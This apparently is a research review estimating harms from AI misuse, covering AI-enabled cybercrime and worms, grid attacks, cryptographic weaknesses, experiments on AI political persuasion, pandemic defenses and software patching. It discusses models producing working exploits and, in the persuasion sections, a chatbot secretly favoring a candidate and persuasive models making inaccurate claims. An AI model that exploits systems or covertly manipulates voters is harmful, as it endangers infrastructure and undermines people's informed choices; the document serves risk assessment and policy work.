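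Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions, which is sensible because most of them come from simulated experts. These agreed closely with the human experts about probabilities but often expected smaller increases in attackers, attempts and damage. Their total for the ransomware model was lower than the humans', and the gap widened as the problems got harder. If the humans were right, the other eight models' figures for what AI adds are probably too low. Test results have also changed since the estimates were made. By July 2026, according to Anterola and colleagues, the best AI models solved about 93% of Cybench but no more than 5 of 47 BountyBench tasks at the first try.

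Anterola and colleagues combine this structure with the $500 billion estimate. They calculate that to keep the additional harm from releasing a model as capable as Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what an ordinary public release allows. That implies an ordinary public release would add about $67 billion a year in harm, or about 13% on top of existing cybercrime. They chose most of the inputs themselves, and the result is proportional to the $500 billion estimate, so it could easily be several times too high or too low.

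A more basic objection is that attackers and defenders adapt. Murray and colleagues describe their link between test scores and risk as static, so it can't account for a bank buying an AI system that spots fraud or a gang switching from banks to dentists. A gang that takes up ransomware because AI has made it easier may also drop some other crime, so adding up the increases in risk from separate models could count the same criminals twice.

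Lukosiute and colleagues think AI could reduce cybercrime overall, since security companies have a strong commercial incentive to use it. But they expect the protection to be uneven. Large companies and rich countries buy most of the world's cybersecurity, while small businesses, hospitals and public agencies in poor countries buy little. If attackers shift to these less protected targets, total harm could rise even as the average defense improves.

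This objection is strongest against long-range forecasts. A static estimate is a reasonable guide to the first weeks or months after a new ability spreads, when attackers can already use it but many defenders haven't yet installed fixes.

### The worst worms so far

The harm discussed so far comes from small incidents. The nearest thing to a cyber catastrophe came in 2017, when two worms, malicious programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next, spread around the world within weeks of each other. North Korea released WannaCry, which locked the files on about 230,000 computers and demanded a ransom. Russia aimed NotPetya at Ukraine, but it also spread to companies in other countries and destroyed their data.

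In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a GovAI study, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate that WannaCry did about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. These may be the most costly cyberattacks ever. The NotPetya estimate relies mainly on a study that added up $1.8 billion in losses at eight infected companies and $7.3 billion at their business customers. A cruder method, based on a claim by Ukraine's finance minister, gives only $2.6 billion. The evidence on WannaCry is worse, and they consider anything from $1 billion to $4 billion credible.

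Both attacks could have been much worse. WannaCry contained an off switch, which a security researcher found and triggered about seven hours after the attack began. Both worms also depended on a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, so many computers were safe. Halstead and Righetti compare several ways of estimating what a worst-case version would have cost in 2017:

| Method | Damage |
|---|---|
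| WannaCry keeps spreading at the same rate for 2 to 13 more hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion |
| NotPetya costs the whole world 0.5% of GDP, as it reportedly cost Ukraine | $408 billion |
| NotPetya destroys 5% of the world's computers, at $500 each | $50 billion |
| Scenarios by the insurer Lloyd's for a similar worm | $85 billion to $193 billion |

(For the third method, their own table gives $25 billion, but 5% of 2 billion computers at $500 each is $50 billion.)

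The trillions in the first row assume that a worm keeps doubling. WannaCry was doubling about every 1.2 hours, and 13 more hours at that rate would have taken it to some 440 million computers. Halstead and Righetti don't believe this figure, because growth slows as a worm runs out of new machines and as people respond by unplugging computers. Damage also grows more slowly than infections. A company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have to close, so losing the rest adds less. They estimate a worst case of around $100 billion for 2017. Security has improved since then, and they think it would be hard for a worm released today to do more damage.

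### What if AI spreads the key ability?

According to Halstead and Righetti, the main obstacle to making such a worm is finding an "elite exploit", a way into very widely used software that gives the attacker extensive control and doesn't depend on any mistake by the victim. The US National Security Agency had secretly developed such tools. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published some of them, and within about two months two states had used them to build both worms. That speed suggests that finding the exploits was the hardest part.

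Some people who could release a damaging worm have done so, and their motive is also better documented than the motive for starting an epidemic. Between 1998 and 2005, when computers were easier to attack, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected anywhere from thousands to tens of millions of machines. Not all of these worms destroyed data, and professional criminals might still prefer to choose their victims because a worm is a clumsy way to make money.

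Working with the Forecasting Research Institute, Halstead and Righetti asked security experts and superforecasters how much AI could change. The respondents read a 16-page background paper that left out the study's own estimates, then compared two versions of 2026. In one, AI had stopped improving in 2025. In the other, a study at the end of 2025 had found that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits after three months of full-time work. The world has perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 moderately skilled hackers. Respondents were to assume that anyone could download the model and that it had no safeguards.

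The median answers were:

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026 | about 12% → 41% | about 5% → 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-destroying worms in 2026 | $15 billion → $67 billion | $10 billion → $33 billion |

The second row implies that AI would add $52 billion a year by the experts' estimates and $23 billion by the superforecasters'. Halstead and Righetti don't trust these totals. Only two worms of this type have done more than $1 billion in damage since 2009, and their combined damage averages under $1 billion a year, so a starting point of $10 billion or $15 billion looks about ten times too high.

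They put more weight on a risk model that multiplies attackers' ability, their willingness and the damage. The model covers only the first major attack of the year, because that attack might frighten everyone into improving their security or inspire imitators. In this model, AI adds about $1 billion to $10 billion in damage a year.

The multipliers are more consistent than the dollar figures, and most answers implied that AI would make the danger three to five times as large. But only 8 experts and 13 superforecasters took part in the first round, and only 4 experts in the second. Halstead and Righetti had recruited the experts largely because they were easy to reach. Respondents also disagreed considerably about which attackers would pose the extra danger.

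They also did not expect AI to reach this level soon. The median expert's date was 2031 and the median superforecaster's was 2029, though a later chapter gives 2032 and 2030. These dates now look much too late. In early 2026, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to turn a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. With the same flaws, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks. None of the attacks that Anthropic made public had every feature of an elite exploit, and expert teams with very large computing budgets produced them. But Halstead and Righetti find it hard to rule out that moderately skilled hackers could reach their threshold with a model of this class without safeguards. Such a model is closer still to meeting OpenAI's description of a Critical model, although that description concerns what the model can do rather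 than what an average hacker can do with it.

The scenario also assumes that the model is released freely. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview to only about 150 vetted organizations, and most respondents expected restrictions like this to lower the risk. The estimate of billions of dollars in additional harm therefore applies to a case where such a model escapes its owner's control or someone publishes an equivalent, not to the models that companies now sell.

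### Why a catastrophic blackout is harder

Power grids are the other standard example of a cyber catastrophe. GovAI's companion study, *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, estimates that an attack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage. That would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as the worst cyberattack on a grid so far, which was comparable to 70,000 people losing power for one day.

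The study considers two methods, physically damaging critical equipment and setting off a cascade of failures that the attackers then keep going. Both are difficult because attackers would have to combine many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets, not because of a single technical obstacle of the kind that limits worms.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack must succeed at 50 independent sites and the attackers have a 90% chance at each. Their chance of succeeding at all 50 is about 0.5%. If AI help made success certain at five of the sites, the overall chance would rise only to about 0.9%. Raising the chance at every site to 99% would bring it to about 60%. But a model that could make an unskilled group that reliable at so many different tasks would have become dangerous in easier ways first, and the GovAI study makes much the same point.

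A few of the most capable states may already be able to cause such a blackout. AI would not necessarily make them more likely to do it, because in peacetime they hold back mainly for fear of retaliation or escalation. The study therefore concludes that the $100 billion blackout is a poor threshold for triggering expensive safeguards against that scenario. It suggests that attacks causing $10 billion in damage, which seem considerably easier, may be a more useful threshold.

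### Can cyberattacks kill on a large scale?

All these estimates are in dollars. The two GovAI studies of cybercrime and worms leave out deaths, a serious omission when comparing cyber misuse with a pandemic. Amodei ranks cyber misuse lower mainly because it is much less likely to kill people.

The most obvious way a computer failure could kill people is by disrupting a hospital. Halstead and Righetti note that NotPetya encrypted virtually every Windows computer at a group of Ukrainian hospitals and infected every one at an American hospital network. WannaCry hit the English health service and cost hospitals an estimated £6 million. When hospitals lose records and test results, they have to cancel operations and send ambulances elsewhere, and some patients who would have lived may die.

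Slightly under 1% of Americans die each year, or roughly 17,000 per 100 million people in an ordinary week. Suppose a worm disrupted all the hospitals that serve 100 million people, and deaths in that population rose by 10% for a month. About 7,000 more people would die. If the week-long blackout in the GovAI study doubled the death rate, about 17,000 more people would die. Either would be a national disaster and would pass OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths. To kill a million people in that week, though, the blackout would have to raise the death rate nearly sixtyfold.

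The percentages here are assumptions, but the way outages cause deaths doesn't depend on them. The death toll is determined by how many people lose a service and for how long, and deaths mostly stop when the service returns. Even after a worm has spread widely, a technician can wipe an infected machine and start again. Mass death would require an outage long enough for water, food and medicine to run out across a large region.

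An attacker would probably have to destroy equipment to keep the power off for that long, and past attacks suggest that this is difficult. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a worm that the United States and Israel used to damage centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. Halstead and Righetti cite a claim by the CIA's then director that the whole operation, including spies and mock centrifuges for practice, cost $1 billion to $2 billion. It may have delayed Iran's enrichment program by several months. AI could make parts of such an operation much cheaper, but it can't recruit a spy or build a test site on its own.

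So a cyberattack could plausibly kill thousands of people, but killing millions would require several unlikely failures at once. The main exception, which none of these estimates includes, is an attack that leads to another disaster, such as a war between states that each believe the other has attacked its power grid.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public and that the findings don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. They have told the US government, restricted access to the findings,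 and kept their methods secret.

Worms exploit flaws in particular programs, and such a flaw goes away when the program's maker fixes it and users install the fix. A weakness in the mathematics of cryptography affects every program that relies on that mathematics, however carefully someone wrote it, and the remedy is to replace the cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to do this over several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Many organizations with less money and fewer engineers will presumably take longer. Replacing the cryptography also won't protect messages that somebody has already copied and stored, if the weakness turns out to make them readable.

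Outsiders cannot yet quantify the expected harm, because it depends on which systems are vulnerable and how much work an attack would take. The announcement makes it more likely that others will find similar weaknesses. Two companies did so independently within months, and the statement points out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. Fear can also cause damage before any attack occurs. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, Axios, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings about encryption had rattled markets.

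The harm from broken cryptography would probably consist mostly of stolen money, exposed secrets and lost trust, so it does little to narrow the gap in deaths between cyberattacks and pandemics. But the risk of such a break makes extreme economic losses more likely. The $500 billion estimate is based on surveys of ordinary crime, and the worm model is based on two attacks that exploited flaws in particular software. Neither accounts for the possibility that a protection almost everyone shares could fail for all at once.

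## How much harm could AI persuasion do?

Persuasion, unlike a pandemic or a cyberattack, has no agreed unit of harm. If false health claims from an AI-run campaign led 100 million people to waste $10 each, they would lose $1 billion in total, though hardly any of them would notice. If a deceptive campaign swung an election, the country might split evenly over whether the result was a disaster or a good one.

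The multiplication is also unusually fragile. One conversation changes an opinion slightly, but a chatbot can hold millions of conversations at once, so a small error in the size of the effect becomes a large error in the total. Much persuasion is also legitimate. A chatbot that wins people over with true and relevant facts has harmed nobody, yet it could score as well in an experiment as one that misled them. (Fraud is a form of deception with an obvious price, and the cybercrime estimates already include it.)

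### How far a conversation moves opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, with 76,977 responses from British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with one of 19 AI models that argued for one side, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

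On average across versions of the experiment, AI moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with the control group. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36–42% of the conversation's effect remained.

Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than one point. Training with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Telling the model to use plenty of facts and evidence helped more, raising the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that someone who combined the best methods could build an AI that moves opinion by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who disagree at the start. Almost 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate.

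The inaccuracy seems to be a side effect of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it became no more persuasive. So deception may not make AI better at changing minds, but a campaign to spread a falsehood only needs the falsehood to be about as persuasive as the truth.

The researchers also had a small open-weight model choose, from at least 12 possible replies, the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist can therefore get much of the benefit without the latest model, so releasing a better one adds less harm than its raw effect on opinion suggests.

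Opinions on policy are easier to change than votes, so experiments about candidates are more relevant to elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). In all three countries, the AI shifted people's preferences more than traditional video advertisements typically do. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

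The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may not carry over to real politics. It also quotes the political communication researchers Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who point out that the models spread inaccuracies unevenly between the two sides even when instructed to be truthful.

### AI against skilled human persuaders

Campaigns can already hire people to argue for them, so the harm AI adds depends on how much better or cheaper it is than those people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI directly with human persuaders. They had the persuaders chat by text with strangers about British policy and offered most groups prizes of up to £1,000. The elite debaters among them, including four world champions, chose the topics and got about eight hours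 of paid preparation. Afterward, 43 of these debaters practiced against the AI that had beaten them and tried again.

The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a neutral chat about something other than politics.

| Persuader | Effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
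| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13–14 |

AI seems to have won by producing more text. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the number of factual claims per conversation predicted the persuasive effect very well, and participants were poor at spotting false claims.

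The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Five months is a long time for a 14-minute chat to have any effect, but most of the effect had faded, so a campaign would have to talk to people close to the vote or keep talking to them.

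Per conversation, AI moves people about four points more than a coached champion could and six or seven more than a canvasser could. The difference in cost may matter more. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and could talk to only a handful of people in that time. A campaign that uses AI is limited by the attention of the people it wants to reach rather than by labor.

### Do people act on it?

People can change their answer on a survey without changing what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking with a persuasive AI raised the share who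 signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the AI's effect on opinions was essentially uncorrelated with its effect on signatures. The approach based on facts about the issue was among the best for changing minds but the worst of eight for getting signatures. The AI mainly changed the opinions of people who disagreed, but it mainly got signatures from people who already agreed. If this pattern holds, experiments on opinion may miss how AI could help a campaign turn out its own supporters.

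In the last of the experiments with human persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, while AI increased it by 21 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

But signing a petition takes only a minute, and donating a bonus costs only a few pence. Participants in all these studies were also taking paid surveys, so the persuader had their attention from the start. Hackenburg and colleagues think the main obstacle outside a survey may be getting people to engage at all.

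### From an experiment to an election

Suppose 5 million people vote in a close election and one side uses AI to win votes by deception. The example starts from the 12.9-point effect on opinion and assumes 40% of it remains after a month, roughly the share that remained with GPT-4o. The other assumptions are invented. Each row adds one assumption to those above it.

| Assumption | Votes gained |
|---|---|
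| Every voter talks to the AI on election day, and each point of opinion becomes a point of vote share | 645,000 |
| The conversations take place a month before the election | 258,000 |
| Only a quarter of the change in opinion affects how people vote | 64,500 |
| Only 2% of voters have the conversation | 1,290 |
| The other side's messages undo half of the effect | 645 |

The final figure is a thousandth of the first. If all 645 votes came from the opponent, the gap between the candidates would change by 1,290 votes. That would have been enough to reverse the 2000 result in Florida, which George W. Bush won by 537 votes, but very few elections are that close.

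The share of voters exposed makes the largest difference. Two percent may be too high for an unfamiliar chatbot that requires a 15-minute conversation about housing policy. But hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. If half the voters used one that secretly favored a candidate, and the other side could not counter it, the same assumptions would move 32,250 votes to that candidate and change the gap by 64,500, or 1.3% of all votes. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies that build and control the most persuasive systems could tilt contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. On these numbers, secret control of a popular chatbot is a much greater danger to an election than a campaign that has to find its own audience.

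A campaign could also use AI to raise turnout among its supporters, which the petition results suggest may suit AI better than getting voters to switch sides. Each extra supporter who votes changes the gap by one vote, half as much as a voter who switches. The 20-point effect on petitions is unlikely to carry over to turnout, because voting takes more effort and usually happens days or weeks after the conversation.

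### What has happened in real elections

Field experiments on ordinary campaigning give good reason to expect AI persuasion to have small effects. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 earlier experiments in the United States with nine of their own. They estimated that campaign contact had, on average, no effect on whom people voted for in general elections. Some early contact changed minds, but the effect faded before election day. The effects of AI persuasion measured in surveys are larger than those of most advertising, but they also fade, and voters outside a survey can stop chatting whenever they like.

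Most evidence about AI in recent elections comes from incidents rather than experiments. Two days before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a phone call in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Biden still won easily as a write-in candidate. By 2026, according to reports that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, campaigns and covert influence operations were using AI to hold text conversations with voters. Such reports show that people are trying to influence voters with AI, but not how many votes they have changed.

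In the most serious recent case, Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election in December 2024, after the first round, because intelligence agencies had reported a coordinated TikTok campaign in favor of the candidate who unexpectedly led. It is unclear how many votes the campaign changed, or whether AI was essential to it, but the country had to hold a new election the following year. Most of the harm came from the court's loss of confidence in the result, so counting changed votes would greatly understate it.

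These cases don't rule out a larger effect, because an operation that worked well might stay hidden, and small changes in a national vote are very hard to trace to any one cause. Still, the evidence from real elections doesn't support a forecast that simply multiplies the survey effects by the number of voters.

### Could persuasion cause a catastrophe indirectly?

Persuasion can contribute to mass death by changing what people do. In 1994, Rwandan radio broadcasters urged listeners to kill Tutsi during a genocide that killed hundreds of thousands of people. An AI-run campaign might inflame a crisis between two nuclear states, persuade people to refuse a vaccine during a pandemic, or help elect a would-be dictator who then ends free elections.

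The argument for taking AI persuasion seriously is that wars and pandemics are already so deadly that a slight increase would matter. Suppose a pandemic that would kill 10 million people comes once every 50 years, and AI-written falsehoods about vaccines, which require no laboratory, raise the death toll by 1%. That is 100,000 extra deaths each time, or 2,000 a year on average. Righetti estimates that lone attackers who try to start an epidemic would also cause 2,000 expected deaths a year without further help from AI, and 12,000 more with it.

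The fading of opinions would not help much in the third case either, because a deception that lasts only until election day can still have permanent results if the winner then abolishes fair elections.

The usual objection is that these chains of cause and effect are too long to quantify. Suppose a chain has five links, and someone can estimate each link to within a factor of 3 in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product of the five estimates is uncertain by a factor of about 12 in either direction (3<sup>√5</sup>). If the errors are all in the same direction, the product could be wrong by a factor of 243 (3<sup>5</sup>).

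The key number in the persuasion estimate isn't based on any measurement. Researchers can count how many novices succeed at laboratory work with AI, but they can't rerun a pandemic without chatbots to find out how many deaths the chatbots' claims caused. This is a better objection than the length of the chain, because Righetti's model of biological attacks also multiplies six uncertain numbers, and one of them could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

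It is even uncertain whether AI persuasion does more harm than good. AI has talked people out of conspiracy theories as well as into them. The 1% increase in pandemic deaths could be a 1% decrease if more people ask a reasonably accurate chatbot about vaccines than encounter the false claims. The direct effect of a biological attack, by contrast, is clearly harmful. An analyst counting only misuse could leave out the beneficial conversations, but would still have to estimate how many people believed harmful claims from AI that they would not have believed from a human source.

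None of this justifies treating the expected harm as zero. An honest estimate would range very widely, with some chance of a large total, and would depend much more on the estimator's views about politics than an estimate for ransomware does.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion and Google DeepMind added it

Two of the leading AI companies made opposite decisions about persuasion within five months. An early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked four categories: persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, and AI that acts autonomously. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025 because it fell outside the company's definition of severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would instead address persuasion through rules for how its models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations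 of misuse, including influence operations.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz can find only one technical reason for excluding persuasion, which is OpenAI's requirement that a harm be either immediate or impossible to remedy. He accepts the logic of leaving out harms that society can deal with as they appear, but objects that persuasion might be impossible to stop or undo once under way. The experiments support OpenAI on ordinary opinion change, which mostly wears off within months, but they are less reassuring about a change of government, which may last.

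In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its own framework. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, keeps it. A model reaches the threshold for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and would likely cause additional expected harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. Additional expected harm is roughly the right measure for a ranking, but Google DeepMind gives no figure for it.

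It also calls the level exploratory, and its reasoning overlaps a good deal with OpenAI's. It argues that harm from manipulation would develop more slowly and that society could defend itself, so very costly measures to prevent theft of such a model aren't worthwhile. It still recommends the same level of security against theft as for models that reach its biological or cyber levels.

Testing for manipulation is difficult because an AI that manipulates people well on one subject may do badly on another. A company that tests only a few subjects could easily miss the one where its model is dangerous. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, by Helen King of Google DeepMind (2026), describes nine studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers told AI models to manipulate participants' choices on subjects including simulated investments and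 dietary supplements. The models were least effective on health, and success in one area didn't predict success in another. Google DeepMind has used these methods to test Gemini 3 Pro, but it says that behavior under the studies' controlled conditions may not match real life.

OpenAI has since brought persuasion back only in its legal-compliance framework, which sets no capability levels for it. OpenAI says there that monitoring after release may suit many of these risks better than testing before release. Its main framework still left persuasion out in September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, links the planned rewrite of the main framework to the Astra model's cyber abilities.

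The remaining difference is mostly about timing. Google DeepMind tests before release whether a model could manipulate people on a dangerous scale, while OpenAI relies more on catching people who misuse its models afterward. Neither company can test or monitor a small open-weight model that a propagandist has trained at home to persuade.

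## How well can society defend itself against each kind of attack?

The offense-defense balance is how hard an attack is to carry out compared with how hard it is to prevent, contain or recover from. Amodei thinks it favors the attacker in biology because a pathogen spreads by itself, while defenders have to organize to detect the outbreak, then vaccinate and treat very large numbers of people. He argues that unless they do this extremely fast, much of the damage will already have happened. He is more hopeful about cyber defense.

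### How fast was the response to COVID-19?

Responding to an outbreak means detecting it, identifying the pathogen, developing countermeasures such as tests, drugs and vaccines, and distributing them.

With COVID-19, the first two stages took about a month. The earliest known patients fell ill in the first half of December 2019, and the Chinese authorities reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia on December 31. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on January 11, 2020. By January 23, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, had started its first three vaccine programs, according to Gavi's *A leap forward in vaccine technology*. (Gavi is an international alliance that pays for vaccines in poorer countries.)

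Regulators authorized the first COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and most of that time went to developing the vaccine and testing it on people. CEPI (2022) found that other vaccines took up to 706 days. Gavi's *Could we get a pandemic vaccine in 100 days?* reports 70 million cases and 1.6 million deaths over those 326 days, both probably underestimates.

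Distribution was slower still. The World Health Organization wanted 40% of people vaccinated by the end of 2021, but shortages caused the world to miss that target. COVAX, a scheme for sharing vaccines with poorer countries, delivered almost two billion doses to 146 countries, but Gavi concedes that it took longer than planned. *Impacts of a delayed and slow-paced vaccination on cases and deaths*, a modeling study of Rio de Janeiro, estimates that starting the campaign 30 days earlier could have prevented about 45% of the deaths that came after vaccination began.

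This record only partly supports Amodei. At least 1.6 million people died before the vaccines arrived, but Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* that the vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths over the following year. So most of the people the virus could have killed were still alive when the vaccines arrived, partly because lockdowns, masks and ordinary caution had slowed the spread. The vaccines would have saved fewer lives if the virus had spread much faster or people had done less to avoid it.

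### Could a vaccine arrive in 100 days?

The 100 Days Mission, which began in 2021, is an international effort to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. *Pandemic preparedness and response*, a survey of experts, cites a model in which the chance of another pandemic as bad as COVID-19 within ten years is 27.5%, falling to 8.1% if effective vaccines are ready within 100 days.

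CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission* aims to have a vaccine ready for initial authorization and large-scale manufacturing within 100 days of someone recognizing the threat. That target doesn't include the time it takes to recognize the threat, or to make and deliver billions of doses afterward.

Even a vaccine ready in 100 days depends on slowing the disease in the meantime. Suppose doctors identify a new virus when a round of infection has 1,000 new cases, and each round takes five days, so 20 more rounds occur before the vaccine is ready. If each case leads to two more, the last round would contain about a billion cases, so in practice the epidemic would have run its course by then. If people can hold the average to 1.2 new cases per case, the last round would contain about 38,000.

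The *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) concludes that the mission's target is "not yet achievable in many areas". The report was published by the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS), which tracks the mission and whose mandate ends in March 2027.

### Biological defenses in 2025 and 2026

Money for pandemic defense has been shrinking. IPPS reports that the United States, Britain, Germany and France all cut funding for international health and research in 2025. The American government closed both Project NextGen, a program for developing better vaccines and treatments, and a network of centers that looked for new antiviral drugs. Treatments had already suffered the steepest funding cuts of any countermeasure. Few candidate drugs are reaching mid-stage trials, and companies have dropped several as outbreaks waned.

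Disease surveillance is also weak. IPPS lists limited early detection among the recurring problems in the 2025 outbreaks, and says that the spread of H5N1 bird flu through American poultry and dairy cattle exposed gaps in animal disease monitoring. Early detection helps a lot. If cases double every five days, an outbreak found 30 days sooner has one sixty-fourth as many cases at the time it is found.

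There has been some progress in pandemic preparedness. Countries adopted a World Health Organization pandemic agreement in May 2025, though they were still negotiating how to share pathogen samples and the benefits from them when IPPS's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026) came out the following January. Vaccine manufacturing is expanding in Africa. AI is helping researchers design vaccines and look for new uses for existing drugs, so the technology that worries Amodei may also shorten the response to a pandemic.

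Some protection works before anyone knows what the pathogen is. A good respirator filters out a new virus as well as an old one, and cleaning indoor air also works against both. Amodei recommends investing in better protective equipment and in far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that can disinfect the air in a room. But equipment has to be in place before an outbreak. In the spring of 2020, many hospitals ran short of masks within weeks.

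Screening DNA orders could stop some attacks altogether. Companies that make DNA on demand can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous pathogen, but Amodei points out that no US federal law requires them to. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 providers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that companies screen unevenly and mostly compare orders with lists of known dangers. The main American list has 63 entries, or about 150 with the items under export control. Such a list will probably miss a new harmful sequence designed by AI. If every company used it properly, it could still catch known viruses, which the lone attackers in Righetti's main model try to make.

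### Patching software

Software fixes, or patches, are easier to distribute than vaccines, which have to be given to each person separately. Once a company has written a patch, it can send it to a billion machines overnight, and many of them will install it automatically.

In practice, patching takes longer than that. In data cited by Halstead and Righetti from 2008 to 2014, half of users took around 100 days to install a patch. Halstead and Righetti lack good recent figures but think it plausible that, for widely used software, 90% of patches are now in place within two weeks to three months. People patch faster when they fear an attack. In 2021, when attackers were exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email servers, owners patched 80% of the servers within 10 days of the fix's release and over 92% within 23 days.

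Halstead and Righetti use the delay in installing patches to work out when AI favors attackers and when it favors defenders, at least for worms. AI can help both sides find flaws, and it helps attackers write exploits and defenders write patches, but it does much less to get the patches installed. They therefore expect a more capable model to increase the danger for the first few weeks or months after its release. Defenders could start to benefit after about 6 to 12 months, as companies replace old programs with new ones already checked with AI. Whether the long-run effect is good depends on how many flaws remain to be found and how much new software people write.

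Developers can try to shorten the dangerous period by giving defenders a strong model first. Halstead and Righetti asked survey respondents about a four-month head start for large software companies and vetted security researchers, followed by a public release without safeguards. The median respondent thought this would be safer than releasing the model to everyone at once, but several doubted that four months was enough.

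### Is finding flaws outpacing fixing them?

Anthropic began an experiment of this kind, Project Glasswing, in April 2026, giving Claude Mythos Preview to organizations that maintain important software so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month or so. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier model two versions before.

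Flaws were harder to fix in open-source software, which anyone can use and which often depends on volunteers. By late May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects. Some maintainers asked the company to slow its reporting.

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for its open-source work, and Openwall (2026) preserves the figures from May. They cover flaws of every severity.

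| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Over these roughly five months, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100. The backlog tripled even though the share patched doubled. The true backlog may be somewhat smaller, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check and some will be false alarms. But human review is the slowest step, and security firms have reviewed only 6,376 of the almost 38,000 possible flaws on Anthropic's list.

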